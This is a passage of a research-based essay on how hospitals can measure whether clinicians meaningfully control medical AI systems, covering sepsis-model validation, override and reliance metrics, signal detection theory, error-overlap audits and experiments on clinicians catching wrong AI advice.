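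A doctor's decision can determine whether a patient counts as having had sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's model at four American health systems. It counted patients as septic only if their organ function had worsened and clinicians had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a doctor dismisses a correct warning, orders neither, and the patient dies of the infection, the patient does not count as having had sepsis. The warning is therefore recorded as a false alarm and the override as correct. If a doctor accepts a false warning about a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the cultures and antibiotics she orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case, and the warning is then recorded as correct.

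Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced version 2, and that the hospitals had already been using warnings from version 1. The switch is therefore unlikely to have distorted the results much. But the earlier rates probably come from years when doctors were also receiving warnings, so comparing the rates can't rule out a distortion that both versions share.

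The software's output can also depend on what the doctor has already done. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Dutta and colleagues report that Kamran and co-workers found that this version's accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment. For version 2, Dutta and colleagues found little or no fall when they excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics. Under one definition, however, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Doctor and software may therefore agree in some cases because the software's inputs already reflect the doctor's suspicion.

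One way around this is to run the software silently. Dutta and colleagues did so for more than five months, storing the scores where clinicians could not see them, so the warnings could not influence treatment. But clinicians can't override warnings they don't see, so a silent test evaluates the software without testing human control. It also has to happen before hospitals depend on the software. Wong and colleagues could not silently run the two versions they studied because the hospitals already depended on them for care.

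These problems make it hard to verify the most important criterion, that human control should make harm less likely and less severe. Even a hospital that counts every patient who came to harm can't count those whom an override saved.

### Many people share control

*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) describes DAISY, a research system that helps assess patients when they arrive at an emergency department. The patient enters personal details, medical history and symptoms on a tablet, and devices measure signs such as temperature and blood pressure. The software then lists possible conditions and suggests tests, and a practitioner approves, amends or rejects the result. Suppose a patient misunderstands a question about chest pain and gives the wrong answer. The practitioner might carefully compare the software's suggestions with the data and approve them because they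 match. Whether anyone can notice the error depends on the patient, on whoever wrote the question, and on whether the practitioner has time to ask it again in person.

When software classifies a patient's medical image, the result depends partly on decisions other people made long before the patient arrived. Typically, doctors recorded their answers for a set of training images, and engineers adjusted the software until they judged that its answers matched the doctors' closely enough.

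In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) discuss what they call the principle of confidence, which allows members of a surgical team, for instance, to assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs until there are clear signs to the contrary. They propose extending it to diagnostic software. A doctor could normally rely on the output, but would have a duty to contradict it if she had serious and concrete doubts, and could not rely on it if the hospital used the software for an unapproved purpose. They acknowledge an objection by Romeo Casabona and Lazcoz Moratinos that a doctor can notice signs of an error only by examining the output, which the principle excuses her from doing.

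An inspector can't tell from the record whether a doctor who never contradicts the software is relying on it reasonably or not looking at all, because in both cases the record contains only acceptances. Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, writing down everyone's role showed that two people were responsible for overseeing it and that each might leave the task to the other.

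This affects the tracing condition most, because each person in the chain can truthfully say that part of the job belongs to someone else. Townsend and colleagues questioned 20 people in Britain, who saw responsibility for addressing harm from medical AI as shared but placed it mainly with regulators. Regulators never see an individual patient's result. Instead of interviewing one radiologist, an inspector could follow a known error from the software to the patient and ask at each step who could have noticed it and who could have stopped it. This takes longer but can reveal a gap that no single interview would.

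### An override may express a preference

Suppose the sepsis warning concerns a woman with advanced cancer who has asked for comfort care only, without antibiotics through a drip. The doctor sees the warning, agrees that it is probably right, and does not act on it. A few days later the patient dies. An expert who reviews her case may conclude that she had sepsis and count the override as an error. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, she did not have sepsis, because she received no antibiotics, so the override counts as a correct rejection of a false alarm. Both verdicts are mistaken because the doctor overrode the warning without disagreeing with it.

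The opposite mistake, in which a doctor accepts a recommendation that follows every guideline but that the patient would have refused if asked, is harder to find. The hospital will count this as a correct acceptance, although nobody considered the patient's reasons. To test whether treatment decisions track those reasons, an inspector would need to know what patients wanted, and Hille and colleagues point out that relatives and staff may also rule out treatments because of their own values.

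Hospitals could ask doctors to record why they overrode a warning, with "patient declined treatment" as one option. This would separate some overrides that follow a patient's preference from those that correct the system. But a doctor who had overlooked a warning could choose the same option to protect herself. A safer method would be to ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and acceptances, and compare them with the patient's account or the notes.

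### Stopping the system can also do harm

For many machines, a natural test of control is whether someone can stop them. This test is weaker in medicine because the patient's illness continues after the machine stops. If a nurse distrusts a reading from a pump that measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically, she can prevent an overdose by switching the pump off, but without insulin from another source the patient may become dangerously ill within hours. If a rural clinic uses software to find malaria parasites because no one there is trained to look for them, switching off the software may leave the patient without a diagnosis.

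A working stop button is evidence of causal power over the system, but it doesn't show that stopping the system makes the patient safer. It also leaves handover untested, so an inspector would have to check who takes over, how soon, and whether that person can still do the task without the system. The inspector would also have to count the harm from stopping too often, because a reviewer who rejects every output will catch every error the system makes but leave some patients without treatment they need.

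### A result from one hospital may not hold in another

The share of warnings that doctors override is a poor measure of control unless one also knows how often the software is right at that hospital. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that used the same sepsis-warning product. To detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a warning threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. At the thresholds needed for that detection rate, 13 per cent of flagged patients in Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University. A Michigan doctor could therefore have dismissed 87 of every 100 warnings and been right every time, but dismissing the same share in Oregon would have meant missing at least half of the sepsis cases among flagged patients.

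Such differences arose partly because each hospital had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so they were not running identical software. Their patients also differed, and Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that began before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital. Laboratory routines mattered too, because the researchers followed Epic's advice and disregarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. In Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because those patients already met the criteria within that hour. At Emory, it excluded about 10 per cent.

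Control is also harder to verify because hospitals use different versions of the same software. Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at all four sites, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. If nurses in Oregon handle warnings from version 2 well, that is little evidence that nurses elsewhere handle warnings from version 1 well. An update can also make a clinician's knowledge out of date, since she may have learned to watch for errors that the software no longer makes. So a hospital that has shown that its staff have epistemic access, or that they do better than the software alone, may have to show it again after each update.

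### Driving, aviation and weapons

In driving, the result of a decision usually appears within seconds, and few people dispute whether a car hit a pedestrian. As in healthcare, nobody observes what would have happened without human intervention. If a driver takes over from an automated car and brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have braked by itself. But engineers can simulate the recorded scene without the driver's intervention and estimate what would have happened. Their estimate depends on how well they have modelled the other road users, yet it is probably better than anything a hospital could calculate for a patient with an infection. Driving also presents other difficulties, because cars receive software updates, drive in unfamiliar places and can't safely stop suddenly on a motorway.

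Bitterman and co-workers adapted the levels of automation used for cars to medical software, from merely presenting data to full automation. Verdicchio and Perin doubt that this works, because it is hard to say how autonomous medical software is when its results depend on so many people. A level also describes only how the work is divided, so it can't be used to verify that the person at that level notices anything.

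Human control is easier to test in aviation because trainers can make an instrument fail in a simulator and watch what the pilots do. The trainers know the right answer because they caused the failure, and written procedures usually specify how the crew should respond. Aircraft of one type resemble each other much more than patients with one disease do, so a result from one crew's simulator is more likely to apply to other aircraft. After an accident, investigators also have flight recordings. But as in healthcare, operators cannot safely stop everything, since a plane in the air has to keep flying, and they find it hard to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong. Hospitals also use simulation, although clinicians may behave differently when they know that no real patient is involved.

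Weapons are easier to test than medical software in some ways and harder in others. On a training range, an army knows which targets are real and can measure how often an operator stops a wrong attack. It also doesn't have to ask what each target would prefer. Holding fire is more often a safe default than withholding treatment, though not for soldiers under attack. In war, however, people may dispute for years whether a dead man was a fighter or a civilian. The witnesses may be dead and the records secret, and enemies try to deceive the system. Hospitals know who their patients were and can often find out what happened to them. Healthcare is harder to test than driving and aviation in most respects, but not clearly harder than real combat.

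### What medicine has in its favour

Doctors checked each other's work long before automated systems were introduced. In one programme cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists reviewed breast biopsies before surgery and found 403 disagreements with the original report in 4,950 cases, about 8 per cent. Not every disagreement was an error by the first pathologist. A hospital with such a programme could compare the second reading with both the software's output and the first reader's decision, provided that the second reader had not seen the software's output.

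When experts disagree about a diagnosis, surgery and later examinations can supply part of a reference standard. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten breast biopsies on which local groups of pathologists had failed to agree. In all ten cases, doctors later removed more tissue and found no cancer, and the patient's next annual mammogram was normal. The researchers had chosen the cases partly for this reason, so they don't show how often disputed cases turn out to be free of cancer. The follow-up could establish that the women had no cancer nearby, but not whether the original samples had contained abnormal cells, since the biopsy might have removed them all.

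Many hospitals also ask staff to report mistakes and near misses. If several radiologists report that the software marks calcified tissue as blood, the hospital can warn their colleagues and test whether they now catch the error. But the hospital can't use these reports to calculate what share of errors staff catch, because errors that nobody notices aren't reported. A ward may also file few reports because its staff are careful or because they are afraid to speak up.

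Medicine's greatest advantage is its tradition of randomised trials. If doctors receive sepsis warnings for a randomly chosen group of patients, that group should otherwise be similar to the rest, so a difference in deaths can be attributed to the warnings. Wong and colleagues cite one such study in emergency care, which examined how quickly patients received antibiotics. Weaker designs, such as before-and-after studies, can mislead. Dutta and colleagues discuss one by Cull and co-workers, who reported 44 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis after a warning based on version 1 was introduced. The study identified patients from billing codes, and staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

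A trial of software warnings tests the software and the doctors together. To isolate the doctors' contribution, researchers would also need a group in which the software's recommendations took effect without review, and ethics committees would rightly hesitate to allow that for sepsis. They might accept it for low-risk decisions, such as the order in which radiologists read routine scans. Even then, the trial would give only an average. It could show that review prevented ten deaths per thousand patients, but not which patients would have died without it.

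## How can control be expressed in numbers?

If a hospital can check a system's outputs against a reference standard, it can sort each reviewed output into one of four groups, based on whether the system was right and what the reviewer did.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct acceptance | False override |
| System is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

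The detection rate, H, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, F, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. A perfect reviewer has an H of 1 and an F of 0. A hospital needs to know both rates, because a reviewer who overrides everything also has an H of 1, and one who approves everything also has an F of 0.

This works best for outputs that are simply right or wrong, such as a flag on a head scan. But a drafted report may contain three errors, of which the radiologist corrects two. The hospital would then have to count errors instead of reports, and decide how to count the correct statements she could have wrongly changed.

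### Two reviewers

Suppose Dr Adams and Dr Brown each review 2,000 outputs of a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Each sees 100 wrong outputs and 1,900 right ones. Dr Adams has an H of 0.60 and an F of 0.05, while Dr Brown has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.20.

| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 1,900 | 95 | 380 |
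| All overrides, out of 2,000 | 155 (7.8%) | 460 (23%) |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 39% | 17% |

Dr Brown overrides three times as often as Dr Adams. She catches more errors, but most of the difference consists of false overrides, so a manager who saw only the override rates could overestimate how much more vigilant she is. When a system is usually right, the override rate depends mainly on F, because there are many more right outputs than wrong ones to reject. Someone who rejected 155 of the 2,000 outputs at random would have the same override rate as Dr Adams but would catch only about 8 of the 100 errors.

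### Discrimination and willingness to override

Dr Brown might catch more errors because she is better at recognising them or because she rejects outputs more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of things apart, can separate these explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for its measures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

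The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some right outputs look odd. The reviewer overrides an output when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also rejects more right outputs, so both H and F rise. Two measures describe her performance:

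d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between a reviewer's average suspicion of wrong outputs and her average suspicion of right ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. The measure c is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If c is positive, she is reluctant to override, and if it is negative, she overrides readily.

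For Dr Adams, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.64, so her d′ is about 1.9 and her c about 0.7. For Dr Brown, the values are 0.84 and −0.84, so her d′ is about 1.7 and her c is 0. Dr Brown catches more errors only because her threshold is lower, and she is slightly worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If Dr Adams lowered her threshold until she also caught 80 of the 100 errors, she would wrongly reject about 276 right outputs, compared with Dr Brown's 380. A hospital that wants fewer missed errors could therefore ask Dr Adams to override more readily. Dr Brown would benefit more from practice in recognising wrong outputs.

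The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If every false override turns a right result into a wrong one, Dr Adams leaves 135 wrong results and Dr Brown leaves 400, so both leave more than the 100 there would be without review. But overlooking a bleed may do far more harm than taking a needless second look at a healthy patient. Dr Adams's review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false override. Replacing her with Dr Brown would catch 20 more errors but add 285 false overrides, which is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 14 times as harmful. Clinicians have to judge the relative harm of these mistakes, because the theory doesn't determine it.

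How a system presents its output can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the system, don't reveal such a shift. It reports that people using "hypothesis-driven" systems, which help them weigh a hypothesis instead of recommending an answer, kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI.

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, an assumption nobody can check from one pair of rates. They also fail for perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each of the four groups. A reviewer who caught 5 of 5 errors then gets a z(H) of about 1.4, and one who caught 20 of 20 gets about 2.0, so the result depends partly on how many errors each reviewer saw.

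Studies also differ in what they count as a "hit", which matters when comparing their results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice, while the formulas above count overriding a wrong output. Switching between these definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

### What the clinician would have decided alone

A low detection rate doesn't show why errors got through. In the invented department described earlier, the radiologists caught only 3 of the 10 bleeds that the software missed before its update, although they would have found 8 of the 10 without software. Of the 7 they missed, about 2 were probably too hard for them anyway, and they missed the other 5 because they were working with software that had not flagged them. Better training in reading scans might help them catch the 2 hard bleeds, but catching the other 5 would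 require a change in how they use the software.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these causes by asking people to decide twice, once before they see the system's advice and once after. They then calculate two shares:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among the cases in which the person was initially wrong and the system was right, the share in which she switches to the system's answer.
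- **Relative self-reliance:** among the cases in which the person was initially right and the system was wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be as high as possible. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or simply thought the same. Relative self-reliance is therefore a detection rate that counts only system errors the person was able to avoid on her own. It is the more direct test of whether a system leads people to abandon correct judgements.

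In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received advice without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 30 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 72 per cent, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right. When the system also highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose to 39 per cent and relative self-reliance hardly changed. The researchers don't expect anyone to reach 100 per cent on both, since some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

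Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance when they reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical and concerned skin lesions or growths found during colonoscopy. When the system disagreed with people and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, so their detection rate was 80 per cent. But they also rejected 66 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them. The two averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4. This isn't comparable with the values for Dr Adams and Dr Brown, because it covers only disagreements, where telling whether the system is right is harder.

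Asking for a first decision may change the result. A radiologist who has already given an answer might defend it more stubbornly than one who sees the scan and the flag together. When a study had not recorded first decisions, Berger and colleagues estimated them from a separate group who judged the same cases without advice. This avoids the problem but gives only averages, so it can't show whether a particular clinician changed her mind.

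*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best results possible from combining their predictions with the system's. This is fairer to the reviewer when a perfect score is impossible, but the hospital has to work out the best possible combination.

### Citations and reliance in dermatology

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the use of the reliance measures. The study tested CORA, a system in which a language model answers medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six skin specialists each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on dermatology, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported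 that answer, and kept or changed their first answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they were initially wrong and CORA was right, a relative AI reliance of 64 per cent. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were initially right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 65 per cent.

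Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions according to whether the physician had judged at least one source to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support in the sources were more willing to accept CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they had a much higher threshold for overriding it. Their d′ was also lower (about 0.3 compared with 1.0), but so few decisions involved a wrong answer from CORA that this difference may be due to chance.

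The physicians had reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters found a supportive source and on 66 per cent of the others. But when CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, which the rise in average accuracy does not show.

The study shows an association but can't establish that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those already leaning towards that answer may have judged its sources more generously. Some wrong answers may also have been plausible enough to mislead people without any sources. The figure of 35 per cent is itself uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment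 that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, merely concern the same topic or contradict them.

### Too few errors to count

Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions but could use only 48 of them to calculate relative self-reliance. Hospitals also have few usable decisions when a system is usually right.

When a system is rarely wrong, a hospital can estimate how often a reviewer rejects correct outputs more precisely than how often she catches errors. Suppose a hospital re-reads 1,000 outputs from a system with a 2 per cent error rate, finds 20 errors, and sees that the reviewer caught 16 of them. Her measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, so she may be missing anywhere from one error in twelve to two in five. If she also rejected 49 of the 980 correct outputs, her false override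 rate is 5 per cent, with an interval from about 4 to 6.5 per cent.

To show a detection rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a hospital would need to test its reviewer on at least 29 errors, and she would have to catch all of them if there were only 29. A reviewer whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, of catching 29 in a row. With 28 errors the probability is 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit. If 2 per cent of outputs contain an error, the hospital would have to re-read about 1,450 outputs on average to find 29 errors, and about 1,900 to be 95 per cent sure of finding that many. If the reviewer misses one error, she has to catch 45 out of 46, which means re-reading about 2,300 outputs on average.

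Good reviewers will often fail this test. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so failing is weak evidence against a reviewer. The test also requires more outputs when the software is more accurate. If the system is wrong in 0.2 per cent of its outputs, it takes about 14,500 outputs to produce 29 errors.

These calculations assume that the reviewer has the same chance of catching each error and that catching one does not affect whether she catches another. If all 20 errors came from one faulty scanner, the hospital would learn little about how she handles other errors. If several radiologists share the work, their average can be good even if one of them signs everything. The sample also has to resemble the cases in which the hospital will rely on her.

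The calculations also assume a perfect reference standard, which medicine rarely has. If the experts who re-read the 1,000 outputs find all 20 errors but also mark 1 per cent of the correct outputs as wrong, they will report about 30 errors. A reviewer who caught 16 of the 20 real errors and rightly accepted the 10 mislabelled outputs would appear to have caught 16 of 30, or 53 per cent, instead of 80 per cent. When errors are rare, even a small rate of mistakes among the experts can make a reviewer appear to miss a much larger share of errors than they did.

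A hospital might try to save work by re-reading every override but only some of the acceptances. In the example, the reviewer accepted 935 outputs, 4 of which were wrong. If the experts re-read a random 200 of them, they have a 38 per cent chance of finding none of the 4, in which case the hospital would conclude that the reviewer had missed nothing.

Because real errors are scarce, researchers often plant them. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists on 100 reports containing 64 errors. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would have taken about 3,200 reports to find as many.

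### When the system and the clinician miss the same cases

How much safety a second check adds depends on whether the clinician and the system make mistakes on the same patients. Suppose software misses 10 per cent of bleeds and a radiologist working alone misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, both will miss 2 per cent of bleeds (10 per cent of 20 per cent). But if the bleeds that are hard for the software are also hard for her, both could miss as many as 10 per cent. With the same individual accuracy figures, she could therefore catch 80 per cent of the software's misses if the two sets of misses are independent, or none if they overlap completely.

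*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how much a language model's errors overlap with clinicians' errors before adopting the model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, and a fixed version of the model would receive the same information. The hospital would judge both against a reference standard and sort the cases by whether both were right, only the model was wrong, only the clinician was wrong, or both were wrong.

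In an example invented by Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician errs in 8 per cent of 1,000 cases, only the model errs in 6 per cent, and both err in 1.5 per cent. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71 per cent of cases. The 1.5 per cent in the example (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.5 per cent) is 2.1 times as high. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors, and that it should set a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

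Their audit needs even more cases than measuring a detection rate does. If the confidence interval includes the limit, they advise the hospital to examine more cases or restrict how it uses the model. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model whose errors are independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. Chance alone produces about 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases, but the whole interval lies below the limit only if there are roughly 2 or fewer. If serious harms occur in about 1 per cent of cases, 1,000 cases would contain only about 10, which Amoei and colleagues regard as a minimum for detecting a problem.

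There is good reason not to assume that physicians and automated systems make errors independently. Amoei and colleagues cite a software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independent errors would have, probably because some inputs were harder for everyone. Chanda and colleagues' counts show a similar pattern. Before the physicians saw CORA's answers, they were wrong in 215 of the 736 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 92. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions, but both were wrong in 44. Several physicians answered some of the same questions, so these aren't 44 separate examples. Exam questions may also differ from a hospital's own patients. However, Amoei and colleagues also cite a comparison by Zöller and co-workers on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians'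 errors differed more from language models' errors than different models' errors differed from each other.

A limit set as a multiple of the shared error rate expected under independence can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. A model that errs in 30 per cent of cases, independently of the clinician, would make the same errors as her in 2.9 per cent of cases and meet the limit. The model in the example shares errors with her in only 1.5 per cent of cases, yet fails. Harm to patients depends on how many errors are shared, whatever the ratio. Amoei and colleagues partly guard against this problem by also requiring the model to be accurate enough, but a hospital would do well to limit the number of shared errors directly.

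Errors that are independent before a system is introduced may not stay independent afterwards. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and co-workers in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3 per cent when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the audit with clinicians who are using the model. They also recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who judges independently.

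Berger and colleagues estimated how well such an arrangement would work by combining the recorded decisions of people who had judged the same cases without advice. If the first person and the system agreed, their answer stood, and otherwise a second person decided. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the system's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the system was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the system's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received the advice directly and could keep their own answer. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the system was right in 77 per cent of cases. A hospital that wants human control as protection against the system's errors might reasonably prefer to give people the advice directly, even though this is less accurate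 overall.

The overlap and the two reliance measures together determine how often the final decision is wrong, provided that clinicians don't change their minds when the system agrees with them:

final error rate = shared errors + clinician-only errors × (1 − relative AI reliance) + system-only errors × (1 − relative self-reliance)

With the error rates from Amoei and colleagues' example and the reliance that Chanda and colleagues measured, a clinician using the model would err in 1.5 + 8 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.35, or about 6.5 per cent, of cases. This is lower than the error rate of the clinician alone (9.5 per cent) or the model alone (7.5 per cent). With the averages from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the result is about 8 per cent, so the clinician would benefit from the model, but the model alone would do better. These rates come from different people and tasks, so the results are only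 illustrations. Even a clinician who always knew whether to trust her own answer or the model's would err in the 1.5 per cent of cases where both were wrong.

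## Do clinicians catch wrong advice in controlled experiments?

In controlled experiments, clinicians have caught from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of a system's errors. They did best when the error was blatant, such as a dangerous dose, and worst when it was consistent with the rest of the patient's record. They also rejected some correct advice. When the system was usually right, their final decisions were often no better than the system's and sometimes worse.

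By 2023, researchers had shown that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing made-up advice presented as AI output. Their accuracy rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 24 points when it was wrong. Even wrong advice made them slightly more confident. Dratsch and co-workers (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category of suspicion. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time. Jabbour and co-workers (2023) tested systematically biased recommendations. These lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues note in *AI Consilium* (2026).

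Those experiments tested how people respond to individual pieces of advice. Later ones also test whether clinicians notice that a system as a whole has become unreliable, and whether a clinician using a system does better than the system alone.

### A heart-sound program that got worse

Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of software. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 (37.5 per cent) were final-year medical students. The others were 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. The researchers told the participants that the software was 96 per cent accurate, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that they became less reliable with each block of ten recordings.

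| Block of ten recordings | Correct recommendations | False alarms | Missed abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In the fourth block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy with the software fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58 per cent of the errors there. Random guessing between the two answers would have scored 50 per cent. Only 6 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the software had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed the decline.

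In every block, participants failed at least one of the two success tests described earlier. In the first block, they did worse than the software alone, which was right 90 per cent of the time. They averaged almost two mistakes each, while the software made one, so they must have rejected roughly one in ten of its correct recommendations. In the other three blocks, they beat the software but did worse than participants judging without it. Beating the software in the last block means little, because a single correct answer was enough. The comparison with unaided judgement matters more there, and it shows that participants would have done better without the software.

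Half of the participants gave an unaided answer before they saw each recommendation. The accuracy of these answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings probably don't explain the fall in assisted accuracy. But participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the software. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the software.

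Results from the last block support this. The software was always wrong in that block, and these participants' first answers were right more than half the time, so they initially disagreed with it on most of the recordings. Yet only 8 of the 24 said, when asked, that the software had become less reliable.

A real malfunction might be harder to notice, because it could be smaller or come and go. All participants also went through the blocks in the same order, and the mismatch between sound and picture appeared only in the last one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the wrong advice or the mismatch caused the results in that block.

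### Judging before seeing the advice

Having people answer before they see the software's answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think for themselves before they can accept advice. Buçinca and co-workers (2021) had reported that such techniques can reduce overreliance outside medicine. Schlicker and colleagues therefore expected participants who judged first to override more wrong recommendations than those who saw the recommendation first.

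They found no such benefit. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52 per cent of the time and the other group 65 per cent. This gap could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that judging first does harm, but it gives hospitals no reason to rely on it either. Many participants recorded a correct answer and then abandoned it.

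Everett and co-workers (2026) tested a language model that gave its opinion either before or after the doctor. According to Bokov and colleagues, in either order, doctors with the model made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources. But the model repeated the doctor's diagnoses much more often when it answered second. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the model and the model's answer from the doctor.

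Judging first may still have other benefits. Schlicker and colleagues think it may help clinicians keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes more time. It also gives the hospital the clinicians' initial answers, which it needs to measure reliance.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians who miss individual errors might still learn from their patients' outcomes that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a drug still under development, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong,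 because both groups responded in the same way.

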